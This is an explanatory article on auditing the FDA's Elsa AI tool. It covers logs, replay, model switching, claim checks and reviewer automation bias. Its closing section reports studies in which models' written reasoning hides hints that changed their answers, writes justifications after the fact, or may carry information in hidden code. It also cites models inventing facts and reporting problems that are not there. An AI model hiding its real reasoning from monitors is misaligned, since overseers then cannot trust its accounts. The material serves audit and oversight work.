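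The chain also can't reveal entries that the software never made, for instance if a reviewer asks the question on a private phone or the logging fails for an hour. Nor does it protect against false entries, because the software fingerprints them in the same way as true ones. To find missing entries, an auditor needs a record that the people running the log don't control. If the supplier's bill shows 5,210 requests for a day and the log contains 5,190, someone has to account for the other 20.

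### What the FDA has published about its logs

The FDA's September 2025 privacy assessment of Elsa appears to be the most detailed public account of what the tool stores. According to the assessment, Elsa keeps users' prompts and document libraries, the text it extracts from uploaded documents, and the model's answers. Other users can't see a reviewer's conversations, so an auditor would need special access.

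The FDA's list covers several rows of the table above, but it doesn't include the exact model version, the settings, the hidden instructions or the passages that a search selected. The list was written to describe personal information, so the FDA may well store these things without mentioning them, and an auditor should ask whether it does.

The FDA leaves it to users to recognise when something in Elsa is a federal record and to apply the right retention schedule. It says it keeps Elsa's records under existing schedules, or indefinitely until it has assessed which schedule applies. Audit log files "may be held for 6 years", though these seem to cover access to the system more than the content of conversations. The time limit for suing the federal government is also six years, but it runs from the agency's decision, which may come after the log entry was made. If a reviewer used Elsa eight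 months before the decision, the log entry could be deleted eight months before the time to sue runs out.

A second FDA privacy assessment, completed in December 2025, covers the Google cloud services behind Elsa. In those services, the agency logs what developers and administrators do, with their usernames and roles, and keeps usage data and billing records. At that time, it didn't store users' questions or Elsa's answers there. An auditor might therefore have to combine two sets of logs to learn whether someone changed the tool on the day of the liver question.

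Both assessments predate HALO's integration with Elsa. In September 2025, Elsa couldn't access the FDA's internal databases, and the agency promised to update the assessment before any integration that changed the privacy risks. Connecting Elsa to HALO looks like such an integration, so the updated assessment should be among the first documents an auditor requests.

The FDA's main public claim about traceability came from Mantha, who said in May 2026 that the agency's retrieval through the Model Context Protocol is fully traceable. Turow also writes that the protocol maintains an audit trail, but this appears to be her own wording.

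To get data through the protocol, the model writes a request naming a tool and the values to use, such as a search for bilirubin results in Study 301. The software around the model sends the request to a server that controls the database. The server returns the rows, and the software adds them to the model's input. Each request and reply is a separate message in a fixed format, so they are easy to record. The protocol's specification recommends that software log tool use, but the protocol doesn't keep the record itself, so whoever builds the system has to add the logging.

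Mantha's claim therefore holds for the model's input data only if the FDA saves the messages. Even then, no message records how the model got from the 61 rows to "three". *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI* (Eglovitch, 2026) covers the same panel but doesn't mention logs.

Chew and Hauke wrote in late May 2026 that nobody outside the agency knew how it preserves custom agents in the records of a particular review. This gap is serious because an agent's instructions may contain the rule that produced an answer. Tala Fakhouri, who moderated the panel, told PharmaVoice in July that the agency still wasn't transparent enough about its own use of AI.

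### Replaying the question

With a good log, an auditor can do a replay, which means giving the same model the same input and checking whether the output is "three" again. A replay can fail even if the log is accurate and nobody has done anything wrong.

Random sampling is the most familiar reason. The model computes a score $z_i$ for each possible next token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities using a setting called temperature, $T$:

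$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that at $T = 1$ the model gives "three" a probability of 70% and "four" a probability of 30%. A replay will return "four" 30% of the time, so a mismatch with the log doesn't mean that anyone falsified it. At $T = 0.5$, the probability of "three" rises to about 84%. As $T$ approaches zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token. The auditor can also reuse the original seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices.

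Neither method guarantees the same answer, because the probabilities themselves can vary slightly. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, if a computer that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 has no effect either. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010.

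A language model performs billions of such additions. To save time, the server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which it adds the numbers. The rounding in a reviewer's answer can therefore depend on how many colleagues are using the tool at the same time. The differences are tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the software picks. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the text can change too.

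The documents these tools search also change. A sponsor may send a corrected dataset, and HALO may then return different rows for the same search. Elsa 4.0 can search what the FDA calls "refreshed secure web data", which may be different next week. If the log contains the retrieved passages, the auditor can skip the search and give them to the model. Running the search again is still useful for checking whether the tool would find different evidence today.

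Finally, the agency or its supplier may have retired the model. No setting can make up for that.

### Work on repeatable output

Researchers have made good progress on the rounding problem since 2025. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) asked a large open-weight model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

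The team rewrote the operations so that the order of the additions no longer depended on batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some optimisation. Later that month, the developers of SGLang, a free program for running language models, reported an average slowdown of about 34% with their own version.

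The choice of hardware also matters. Yuan, Li, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, turned off random sampling and varied the batch size and the number and type of processors. One model's accuracy changed by up to 9%, and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens. Reasoning models write long texts, so a small difference can grow as the text continues. Computing with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones made the answers much more consistent but slowed processing.

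*LLM-42* (Gond et al., 2026) reduces the extra computation by applying the strict method selectively. The system generates text in the ordinary fast way. For requests that need repeatable output, it then rechecks the text with a fixed order of additions and redoes any part that fails. An agency could use this for counts that go into an assessment and leave meeting notes on the fast setting.

A rerun doesn't always have to match the recorded answer exactly. Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, feed a recorded answer through a trusted copy of the model with the same seed and check, token by token, how closely it fits what that copy would have produced. Rounding causes a few small deviations, while a different model causes many more. In their tests, about 300 tokens were enough to detect a version of the model compressed to save memory. An auditor could use such a method to test whether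 the model named in the log wrote the answer, although a one-word answer would be too short.

An agency can adopt these methods on its own if it runs an open-weight model on servers it controls, but if it rents a model, it depends on what the supplier offers. Google's documentation for Gemini, for example, has described a fixed seed as a best effort that doesn't guarantee identical output.

### Elsa's move from Claude to Gemini

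In February 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over safeguards on the use of Claude. That month, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). HHS cut off its staff's direct access to Claude on 2 March. According to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*, an FDA employee could still reach Claude through Elsa just after the announcement. A banner on an internal FDA site announced that Gemini, which Elsa already offered, would become the primary model. By April, Clinical Leader's *Navigating Elsa's AI Transition* described the move as under way.

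For some time, Elsa could answer with either model. This overlap had begun by September 2025, when the privacy assessment already listed both Claude Sonnet and Gemini. If the only source note in a review from that period is "source: Elsa", an auditor can't tell which company's model produced the answer. Even "Claude Sonnet" isn't precise enough, since Anthropic has released several versions under that name.

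Other parts of Elsa may have changed along with the model. Chew and Yang (2026), in *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini*, point out that the FDA had adapted Elsa's prompts and document search to Claude. They argue that the agency had to rebuild and retest the whole system, and they doubt that a rushed change left time for this. They are lawyers who advise sponsors, and they offer no test results, but their technical point is sound. If the new system also uses a different model to match questions with passages, the same question may retrieve different documents. Reviewers also had to adjust. The FDA employee told NOTUS that the agency had spent a year training reviewers to write prompts and that losing Claude would wipe out 18 months of work.

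Suppose a reviewer asked the liver question in January 2026 and Claude answered "three". In December, an auditor runs the saved prompt through Elsa, and Gemini answers "four". The auditor would learn that the current model gets this question right, but would learn very little about why the earlier model got it wrong or how many other counts it got wrong before March.

To rerun the question properly, the auditor would need the same version of Claude and the old instructions and search system. The model may still exist, since Anthropic promised in 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. But the FDA would need access to it, and a federal auditor would have to check whether the order still forbids its use. An outside expert could perhaps use a commercial version, but couldn't send it a sponsor's confidential data without permission. The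 FDA doesn't appear to have said whether it kept any way to rerun old questions.

Before an agency retires a model, it could at least run a fixed set of important past questions through both that model and its replacement and save the results. The agency would then still have some evidence of the old model's errors after losing access to it. Chew and Yang advise sponsors to ask the FDA for notice if the model changes during a review, which would also give the agency a reason to track model changes.

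### What a complete log leaves out

Suppose that none of this goes wrong. The log for the liver question is complete, its hash chain is intact, and the auditor replays the question on the original model and gets three again. The auditor can be confident that the tool gave this answer to this input, but still doesn't know the rule behind it. The tool would have reached three if it had done any of the following:

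- counted a patient only if both results came from the same day
- allowed a few days between them, but fewer than seven
- ignored unscheduled visits
- ignored results from local laboratories
- overlooked one of the 61 rows

The fourth patient fits all these explanations, because the bilirubin result came a week after the ALT result, from a local laboratory at an unscheduled visit. Which explanation is correct matters for other reviews, because a tool that ignores local laboratories could miss even patients whose two results fall on the same day, while a tool that occasionally overlooks a row could miss any patient.

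Replaying the question 1,000 times wouldn't help the auditor choose between them. With the original seed and a fully repeatable system, the tool would repeat even an unlucky random choice every time. With different seeds, the auditor could find out how often the tool answers three, but the model could be applying any of the first four rules consistently. If the log includes the model's written reasoning, it may mention a rule, but that may not be the rule the model applied.

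### Letting a program do the counting

For calculations, the agency can avoid much of this problem by having the tool write a program and letting ordinary software run it. The log then contains the rule. In the liver example, the central part of the program might look like this:

```
for patient in patients:
    for liver in patient.raised_alt_or_ast:
        for bilirubin in patient.raised_bilirubin:
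            if bilirubin.day == liver.day:
                cases.add(patient.id)
```

The program compares each patient's raised results in pairs and counts the patient if the two dates are equal. A reviewer who knows the analysis plan can see the mistake in the fourth line. Replacing that line with `if 0 <= bilirubin.day - liver.day <= 30:` and running the program again gives a count of four patients.

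The auditor no longer needs the language model. The program gives the same count on the same data however busy the server is, and it would still run if the agency had retired Claude years ago. Nobody has to find out why the model chose equal dates. The agency can treat the program like one from a sponsor. The agency should also save the versions of the programming language and packages, since those caused much of the trouble in the R Consortium's tests.

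The agency needs a few more safeguards. The model might run the program, get four and still write "three" in its answer, so the software should copy the number into the answer directly. The model might also write several programs and report only one result, so the log should keep every program. An earlier search might have removed the fourth patient before the program started, so the log should include that search too. The program also shouldn't use a language model to decide whether each patient has liver injury, because that would hide the rule again.

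Some questions can't be answered by a short program. If a reviewer asks how many doctors' notes describe symptoms of liver failure, a person or an AI tool has to interpret the notes. The tool can still fill in a table with a yes or no for each patient and the sentence it relied on, and a program can add up the answers. An auditor couldn't read a general rule from this table, but could look up any patient and see how the tool had classified the notes.

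When the FDA announced Elsa 4.0, it didn't say whether the tool does calculations by running code or whether the agency saves the code. Chew and Hauke advise sponsors to ask the FDA to check any AI-generated analysis against the trial's analysis plan. They also suggest that if the FDA shows a sponsor an AI-generated chart, the sponsor request the dataset behind it, its version date and the assumptions. The sponsor should also ask for the program, because it may contain an assumption nobody at the agency has noticed.

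## Testing the AI's outputs against the evidence

If the AI tool answers without writing a program, the auditor has no rule to read but can still compare the answer with the submission. This works however opaque the tool is, and it doesn't require the supplier's cooperation.

### Checking each claim against its source

The auditor first splits the AI's answer into claims that can each be true or false on their own. For example, "Three patients met the criteria", with links to their records, makes one claim about each patient and implies a fourth, that nobody else met the criteria. Suppose the records confirm that all three patients qualify, but the fourth claim is false. An audit that only follows citations would miss the error, because no single record could support that claim and so it has no link.

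When a claim has a citation, the auditor checks that the document exists, that it contains the cited fact, and that the fact supports the claim. The last check is easy to skip. Suppose the tool writes that a patient's ALT returned to normal after she stopped taking the drug, and links to a normal result from day 90. If she took the drug until day 95, the result is real but doesn't support the claim.

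In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu and colleagues (2025) had language models answer medical questions, then split the answers into statements and compared each statement with its cited source. About 30% of the statements from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, lacked support even when the model could search the web. Newer models may well do better, but the result is a good reason to doubt that requiring citations stops models from making claims up.

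The team checked the claims with another language model, whose judgments matched those of a panel of doctors 88% of the time. That makes it useful for screening many claims, but not for settling them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 claims are false, and an automated checker flags 90% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. It flags 90 false claims and 495 true ones, so about 85% of the claims it flags are true, and it misses 10 false claims. A person has to settle the flagged claims and should also check a sample of the others.

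In *Don't Make AI Smarter. Make It Traceable*, Pandey (2026) argues that companies should restrict an AI tool to one approved source document, so that an inspector can trace every sentence to a signed page. This would make citation checks much faster. It wouldn't reveal the fourth patient, because the answer contains no sentence about that patient to trace.

### Searching for what the tool left out

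Precision is the share of reported cases that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that the tool reports. In the liver example, precision is 3 out of 3 and recall is 3 out of 4. To measure recall, the auditor has to start from the data, just as an inspector starts from a patient's file to check that every result is in the listing.

The best way to check a count is to write a program from the analysis plan and run it on the full dataset. An auditor who has to work by hand should narrow the search first, because checking 100 of the 1,197 unnamed patients at random gives only an 8% chance of including the missing one. The log shows that the tool's search returned raised results from 38 patients, so the auditor can check the 35 that the tool didn't name. Repeating the search with broader limits could also find any patient the first search missed.

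Documents are harder, because nobody knows how many relevant passages there are. Two separate searches can provide an estimate. Suppose the tool finds 40 reports of jaundice, and the auditor, using different search terms and software, finds 30, of which 24 are also on the tool's list. The tool found 80% of the auditor's reports. If it found 80% of all reports, the total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{24} = 50$$

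where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers that each search found and $m$ is the overlap. The two searches found 46 different reports between them, so about four are still missing. Biologists use this method to count animals. It assumes that a report missed by one search is no harder for the other to find, which is optimistic, since both may fail on the same badly scanned pages. The true number missing is therefore probably higher, especially if the same language model did both searches.

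### How many claims to check

If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen claims and finds no errors, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Each error the auditor finds raises that limit. The same calculation applies to the 300 trial participants who took Drug A.

| Errors found in 300 claims | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
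| 3 | 2.6% |

With no errors, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of claims, so getting it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 claims.

This arithmetic treats the claims as independent. If the auditor takes 15 claims from each of 20 answers, one bad search could spoil all 15 claims in an answer. The effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

where $k$ is the number of claims per answer and $\rho$ measures how strongly errors cluster within answers. With $\rho = 0.2$, the 300 claims are worth only 79 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to nearly 4%. Taking one claim from each of 300 answers avoids this.

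Even a well-drawn sample will usually miss rare, serious errors. If one claim in 2,000 contains a mistake that could change a decision, a sample of 300 has a 14% chance of including one. But reviewers who rely on 100,000 claims a year would encounter about 50 such errors. An auditor should therefore check every claim that a safety conclusion depends on, including statements that something did not happen, and sample the rest.

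The result also applies only to the kinds of questions in the sample. Suppose 290 of the 300 claims come from summaries of drug labels and 10 are counts of patients. If all 10 counts are correct, the error rate for counts could still be as high as 26%. The FDA's device centre acknowledges a similar problem in the products it regulates. In a discussion paper quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026), the centre says that generative AI may accept such a wide range of inputs that testing on a representative sample is impractical.

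Drawing the sample from the log of reviewers' questions helps because it tests the tool on what reviewers actually ask. But both the questions and the tool will change. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* describes a pre-launch test as a snapshot of one model version and one test population. An agency should draw a new sample after any significant update.

### Changing one fact to expose the rule

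A claim check can show that "three" is wrong without showing why. To investigate, the auditor can copy the trial data, change one fact in the copy and ask the AI the same question again. The auditor uses a copy because nobody should alter the submission.

The auditor moves the fourth patient's bilirubin test from day 64 to day 57, the day of the raised ALT, and changes nothing else, so the result still comes from a local laboratory and an unscheduled visit. The count rises to four. The tool can evidently use such results, so it had missed the patient because of the gap between the dates.

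A rule that allowed a gap of a few days would also give a count of four, so the auditor also checks day 58. The numbers under each possible rule are the counts it predicts.

| Day of the bilirubin test | Same day only | Gap under 7 days | Ignores unscheduled visits | Ignores local laboratories | Tool's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 (original) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 57 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
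| 58 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the same-day rule fits all three answers. The auditor never had to see the model's weights or ask it to explain itself.

The tool might also have overlooked the row by chance, so the auditor should repeat each version of the question. Suppose the tool answers three in all 20 attempts with the original data and four in all 20 with the day-57 data. If the date made no difference, the chance of this split would be less than one in 100 billion. If the software sorts results by date, a new date also moves the row to another place in the table, which could itself change the answer. The auditor can check this by moving the original row to that place without changing its date. If the answer is still three, the position isn't the cause.

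This method works best on the original model with the documents saved in the log. It can't show where the rule comes from, which might be a hidden instruction or the model's interpretation of the word "met". It also tests only the explanations the auditor has thought of, and a less obvious rule could fit the same three answers. Further changes, such as moving both tests to another month, would make the conclusion more secure.

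The tool's patient count should stay the same if the auditor renumbers the patients or replaces the sponsor's name with that of an unknown company. If the sponsor's name affects how the tool describes a liver risk, the agency has a much more serious problem than a count that is off by one patient.

The same approach can test how the tool weighs evidence. According to Turow, the FDA's Steven Musser warned at the May 2026 conference that AI may report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three found it safe, without assessing the quality of any of them. An auditor could keep every paper's conclusion but change the methods, so that the three papers describe large randomised trials and the other 100 describe single patients. If the tool's summary stays the same, the tool is counting papers without considering their quality.

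### Rewording, repeating and planting errors

The auditor can reword the question to help determine whether the tool lacked an instruction or miscounted. The new question might ask how many patients had the bilirubin rise "within 30 days after" the ALT rise. If the tool now answers four, it can apply the right rule when given it, and the agency could fix the problem by giving it the analysis plan. Other rewordings, such as replacing "How many patients met the criteria?" with "List every patient who met the criteria," should not change the count.

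The auditor can also ask the tool the same question many times, each time in a new conversation. If the answer is "three" in 14 of 20 runs and "four" in the other six, reviewers shouldn't rely on a single run. If the answer is always "three", the auditor learns only that the tool is consistent, as with a successful replay.

A planted error gives the auditor a test with a known answer. For liver injuries, the auditor could build a dataset in which one patient's bilirubin rises 30 days after the ALT and another's rises after 31, so that only the first should count. A third patient could have bilirubin in different units. The test should also include a dataset with no cases, because a tool can report problems that aren't there. In an informal experiment with synthetic manufacturing records, Pandey found that a model that was good at catching messy errors also confidently reported nonexistent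 problems in a clean record.

Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Model Assurance Analysis*, planted one made-up detail, such as a non-existent laboratory test, in each of 300 short patient descriptions. Six language models repeated or elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and settings. Telling the models to use only validated information and admit uncertainty reduced the average from 66% to 44%. These were mostly 2024 models, so the percentages probably don't apply to current ones, but a drug agency could easily run the same test on its own tool.

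Government auditors already test offices by planting errors. Glenn, in *GAO covertly tested 26 requests for service members’ records from the Pentagon*, describes how GAO posed as a fictitious requester and deliberately included flaws in some requests. The military processed 18 of them, and in response to one flawed request the Army released personal information it should have blacked out. GAO said the result couldn't be generalised to the whole department, but it showed that the failure could happen, which is often what an auditor most needs to learn from a planted error.

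### Error rates measured on medical and drug documents

*A Framework to Assess Clinical Safety and Hallucination Rates of LLMs for Medical Text Summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025) tested a language model that wrote clinical notes from transcripts of consultations. Doctors checked the notes sentence by sentence. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.5%) contained something invented. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, the model left out 1,712 (3.5%) that belonged in the notes.

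The two rates have different denominators because omissions don't appear in the notes, so the doctors had to look for them in the transcripts. They classed 84 inventions and 286 omissions as major, meaning that the error could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it. A citation check would have caught none of those omissions.

In *FDARxBench*, Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026) tested commercial and open-weight models on questions about drug labels. They found substantial gaps in the models' ability to keep to the facts in a label, find information in long documents and refuse a question when they should. Refusal matters because a reviewer may ask for a dose or a risk that the label doesn't contain, and the right answer is that it isn't there. The FDA's Office of Generic Drugs worked with the Stanford researchers on the benchmark, according to the agency's *Large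 Language Models for Interrogating Drug Labels* (2026). The benchmark is a useful starting point for auditing Elsa, but labels are short and tidy compared with a full submission.

Health agencies have also released results that are hard to interpret. DistilINFO reports that when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tried out an OpenAI research tool, 94% of prompts produced "high-quality" reports. That figure means little unless readers know how the graders defined "high-quality", because a well-written report can still leave out a crucial study.

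### What is known about REN Bench

The FDA has its own test, REN Bench, which Turow describes as an automated framework for validating language models' outputs against the agency's datasets. There appears to be no public account of its questions, scoring or results.

Testing the AI on the agency's own data is an advantage, because general medical exams don't resemble a reviewer's work. But an auditor can't conclude much from knowing only that a test exists. The FDA would have to say whether REN Bench covers counts and searches as well as simple facts, whether it penalises omissions, and who decided the correct answers. If a language model does the grading, the FDA should know how often that model is wrong. The auditor would also want the scores for each version of Elsa, particularly from before and after the move from Claude to Gemini.

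The agency also disclosed little about its earlier testing. In May 2025 Makary said he was "blown away" by the FDA's first trial of AI in scientific review, but King & Spalding noted that the announcement gave few details. More recently, staff in the FDA's cancer centre have tested prompts against past reviews and used AI alongside ordinary review, according to Citizen Portal's *FDA outlines AI governance*. That account appears to be a machine-written summary of a meeting, so its details need checking.

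Running the tool alongside ordinary review is a good design if the reviewer finishes before seeing the AI's answer, because each can then be checked against the other. Past reviews are also good test material, but staff should set some aside while they improve the prompts. Otherwise the prompts may work only on the reviews used to develop them.

### What 98% accuracy in redaction means

Agencies redact, or black out, personal details, trade secrets and other protected material before releasing documents. FDA officials told the May conference that AI-assisted redaction had reached 98% accuracy, according to Turow. In November 2026, the health department (HHS) reported in its *SI FOIA Pilot Overview* that records submitted for its review had an error rate below 5%. The two figures may describe different tools, and neither comes with a definition of an error.

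Suppose 200 of 10,000 passages in a set of documents contain trade secrets. A program that redacts nothing would handle the other 9,800 correctly, so its accuracy would be 98% even though it released every secret.

HHS reports that in one run, its system processed 13,089 pages in about eight hours and made 148,813 redactions, or about 11 per page. If the 5% limit applied to redactions, up to about 7,400 of them could be wrong. If it applied to pages, up to about 650 pages could contain an error.

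The department adds that staff found no unredacted names, personal addresses or identifying numbers in the pages they checked by hand. It doesn't say how many pages they checked. If they checked 100 random pages, nearly 400 pages in the whole set could still contain a missed detail. If they checked 3,000, up to about 13 could.

A system can also redact every name by blacking out far too much. Abigail Kunkler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, quoted in FedScoop's *Homeland Security plans to add more AI to FOIA processing*, warns that AI trained on past FOIA responses will copy agencies' habit of redacting too much. Excessive redaction could hinder outside auditors of the FDA, who may depend on released documents to learn how its reviewers use AI.

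To make sense of either figure, an auditor would need:

- the unit the agency counted (passages, redactions, pages or documents), how many of them staff checked, and how they chose them
- separate rates for protected material that the tool missed and for material it redacted unnecessarily
- the seriousness of each error, since releasing a patient's name or a drug's manufacturing method does more harm than releasing an office phone number
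- whether staff measured the errors before or after a person corrected the tool's suggestions

HHS may already hold much of this. In a privacy assessment, HHS (2026) describes an AI redaction system from Anata, then in its test phase, that logs the AI's suggestions and what reviewers did with them. HHS keeps logs that contain the exact redacted text for 18 months. The department's November overview doesn't name its software, so this may be a different system. With such logs, an auditor could count how many suggestions reviewers accepted, changed or rejected. But the logs can't show errors that reviewers missed, so a second team would have to recheck a sample without seeing the first reviewers' decisions.

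### How well people catch AI errors

Elsa shows its users the notice "Elsa can make mistakes. Please verify responses," which RAPS (2025) found in the tool's first days. At a conference that month, Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's AI chief, also pointed to training and pop-up messages, and argued that FDA staff are brilliant people who know when something isn't right. According to RAPS, he said the agency was unlikely to release anything that "a lot of eyes" had not reviewed.

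Expertise only partly protects reviewers from an AI's errors. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the ratings were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the scans correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

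Training doesn't remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, chosen at random, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. They averaged 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the doctors who got sound advice.

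An older experiment comes closest to the fourth patient's case. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) had people monitor a simulated flight with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Training about automation bias made them less likely to follow a wrong instruction from the aid, but no less likely to miss an event it failed to report. Two-person crews did no better than people working alone.

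That is a problem for Walsh's argument. If three readers work independently and each has a 50% chance of noticing an error, all three will miss it only 12.5% of the time. But if the second and third readers see only a draft that gives the number of patients as three, they have almost no chance of finding the fourth. More readers help if at least one of them checks the draft against the dataset.

None of these experiments tested drug reviewers, who have months rather than minutes and can ask the sponsor questions, so reviewers' error rates could be much lower. The experiments still make it unsafe to assume that an expert who has read an AI answer has verified it.

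Some evidence also suggests that people lose skills when they rely on AI. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the drop. The FDA could look for a similar effect by having reviewers assess some old submissions without Elsa every year and comparing their results over time.

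### Do FDA staff verify everything?

When the FDA launched Elsa 4.0, it said its experts verify "all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". Officials call this approach "human in the lead", according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* (2026). The agency hasn't published evidence of how often reviewers do these checks or what they find.

A reviewer who uploads two test reports can realistically verify all the inputs. This is much harder when HALO selects the documents, because the reviewer would have to know which relevant ones the search missed. If the tool runs a short program, the reviewer can verify the analytic process by reading it. If the model counted the patients itself, the reviewer would need an independent count or an altered-data test like the one with the bilirubin date. Reviewers are unlikely to do this routinely. They probably read the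 outputs, but the experiments suggest they will miss some errors.

The agency's claims about speed, such as Makary's story of days of work done in six minutes, make it less plausible that reviewers fully verify the AI's output. Checking can be quicker than doing the work, for example when a reviewer can confirm a claim by following one link. But a reviewer who wants to be sure that nothing is missing from a long submission has to repeat much of the search, which takes far more than six minutes. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told Congress in April 2026 that more than 90% of FDA reviewers used AI tools, so even small lapses in verification would affect many reviews.

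The FDA's statement is best read as a policy, and an auditor can test whether staff follow it. With the agency's permission, the auditor could plant 60 errors of varying seriousness in AI answers, including omissions, and count how many the reviewers correct. Someone would have to remove the errors reviewers missed before they reached a real assessment. If reviewers caught 45, the catch rate would be 75%, with a plausible range of about 63% to 84%. At that rate, if a tool gets 2% of its claims wrong, about 0.5% of the claims reviewers adopt would still contain errors. The auditor should report omissions separately, because reviewers may catch nearly every invented study and still miss most of the patients the tool left out.

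## Reading the model's written reasoning

Altering one date at a time exposed the same-day rule, but only because the auditor had thought to test dates. Many models write text before they answer, and the text from a single run, which researchers call a trace, might contain the rule. If the trace includes a line such as "match each raised ALT with a bilirubin result from the same day", the auditor has a likely explanation within minutes.

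### Why a trace looks like a reviewer's notes

A reviewer's working notes help an auditor because the reviewer writes them during the work, in language colleagues understand. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues against treating a model's written reasoning as an explanation, although it seems to share both properties and many researchers treat it as one. In the paper's sample, 16 of 42 medical AI papers that used written reasoning also presented it as a way to make the model interpretable.

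The resemblance weakens when you consider how a model learns to write this text. Developers typically let the model write at length and reward it when the final answer is right. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) compares the text to activations, because this kind of training shapes the text only through its contribution to the answer. If a model counts patients correctly during training but writes a false account of how it counted, it earns the same reward as it would for a true account.

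When the reasoning text isn't graded, training also doesn't push the model to make it look respectable. A trace can therefore contain things that a polished answer would leave out, such as "the user seems to want a low number". An agency should be careful about asking a supplier for tidier reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn that training on the text itself may make it a poorer record of how the model reaches its decisions.

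*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a trace can mislead. The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing, even though the words don't describe that computation. Or the wording may carry information in a hidden code. An auditor at a drug agency should worry most about the first two, which don't require the model to hide anything.

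### Planting a hint and looking for it in the text

Nobody has a true account of how a model reached its answer to compare with its written reasoning, so researchers introduce an influence they control. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

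Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known version of this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Richard Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and graduate-level science. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so a long trace shouldn't reassure an auditor.

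Both models date from early 2025, so these rates may not hold for current models. The result could still matter for reviews from that year, because Elsa was using an unspecified version of Claude Sonnet.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and more explicit hints. The answer switched to the one suggested by a written hint in 10,276 runs. Another language model then judged whether each trace had relied on the hint, and found that about 70% had. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and a model's size did little to predict it. The kind of hint also made a large difference:

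| What the hint told the model | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The models were least likely to acknowledge the first two hints, which are also the most likely to occur in a drug agency. A reviewer might paste in last week's draft, or add that a senior colleague suspects the drug isn't to blame.

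These percentages depend heavily on how researchers score the traces. Young also used a second method, which searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and sent only unclear cases to a panel of language models. By that method, 97.3% of traces acknowledged the professor, compared with 53.9% by the main method. A trace can repeat the professor's opinion without saying that the answer depends on it. For DeepSeek-R1, Young's main method gave a rate of 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a changed model and looser scoring may explain the gap.

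A simple keyword search also found the hint in about 87.5% of the traces on average, but in only 28.6% of the final answers, so an auditor who read only the answers would often miss it. For one model, it appeared in 93% of the traces and none of the answers. Reviewers usually copy from the answer, so an influence disclosed in the trace may be left out of the assessment.

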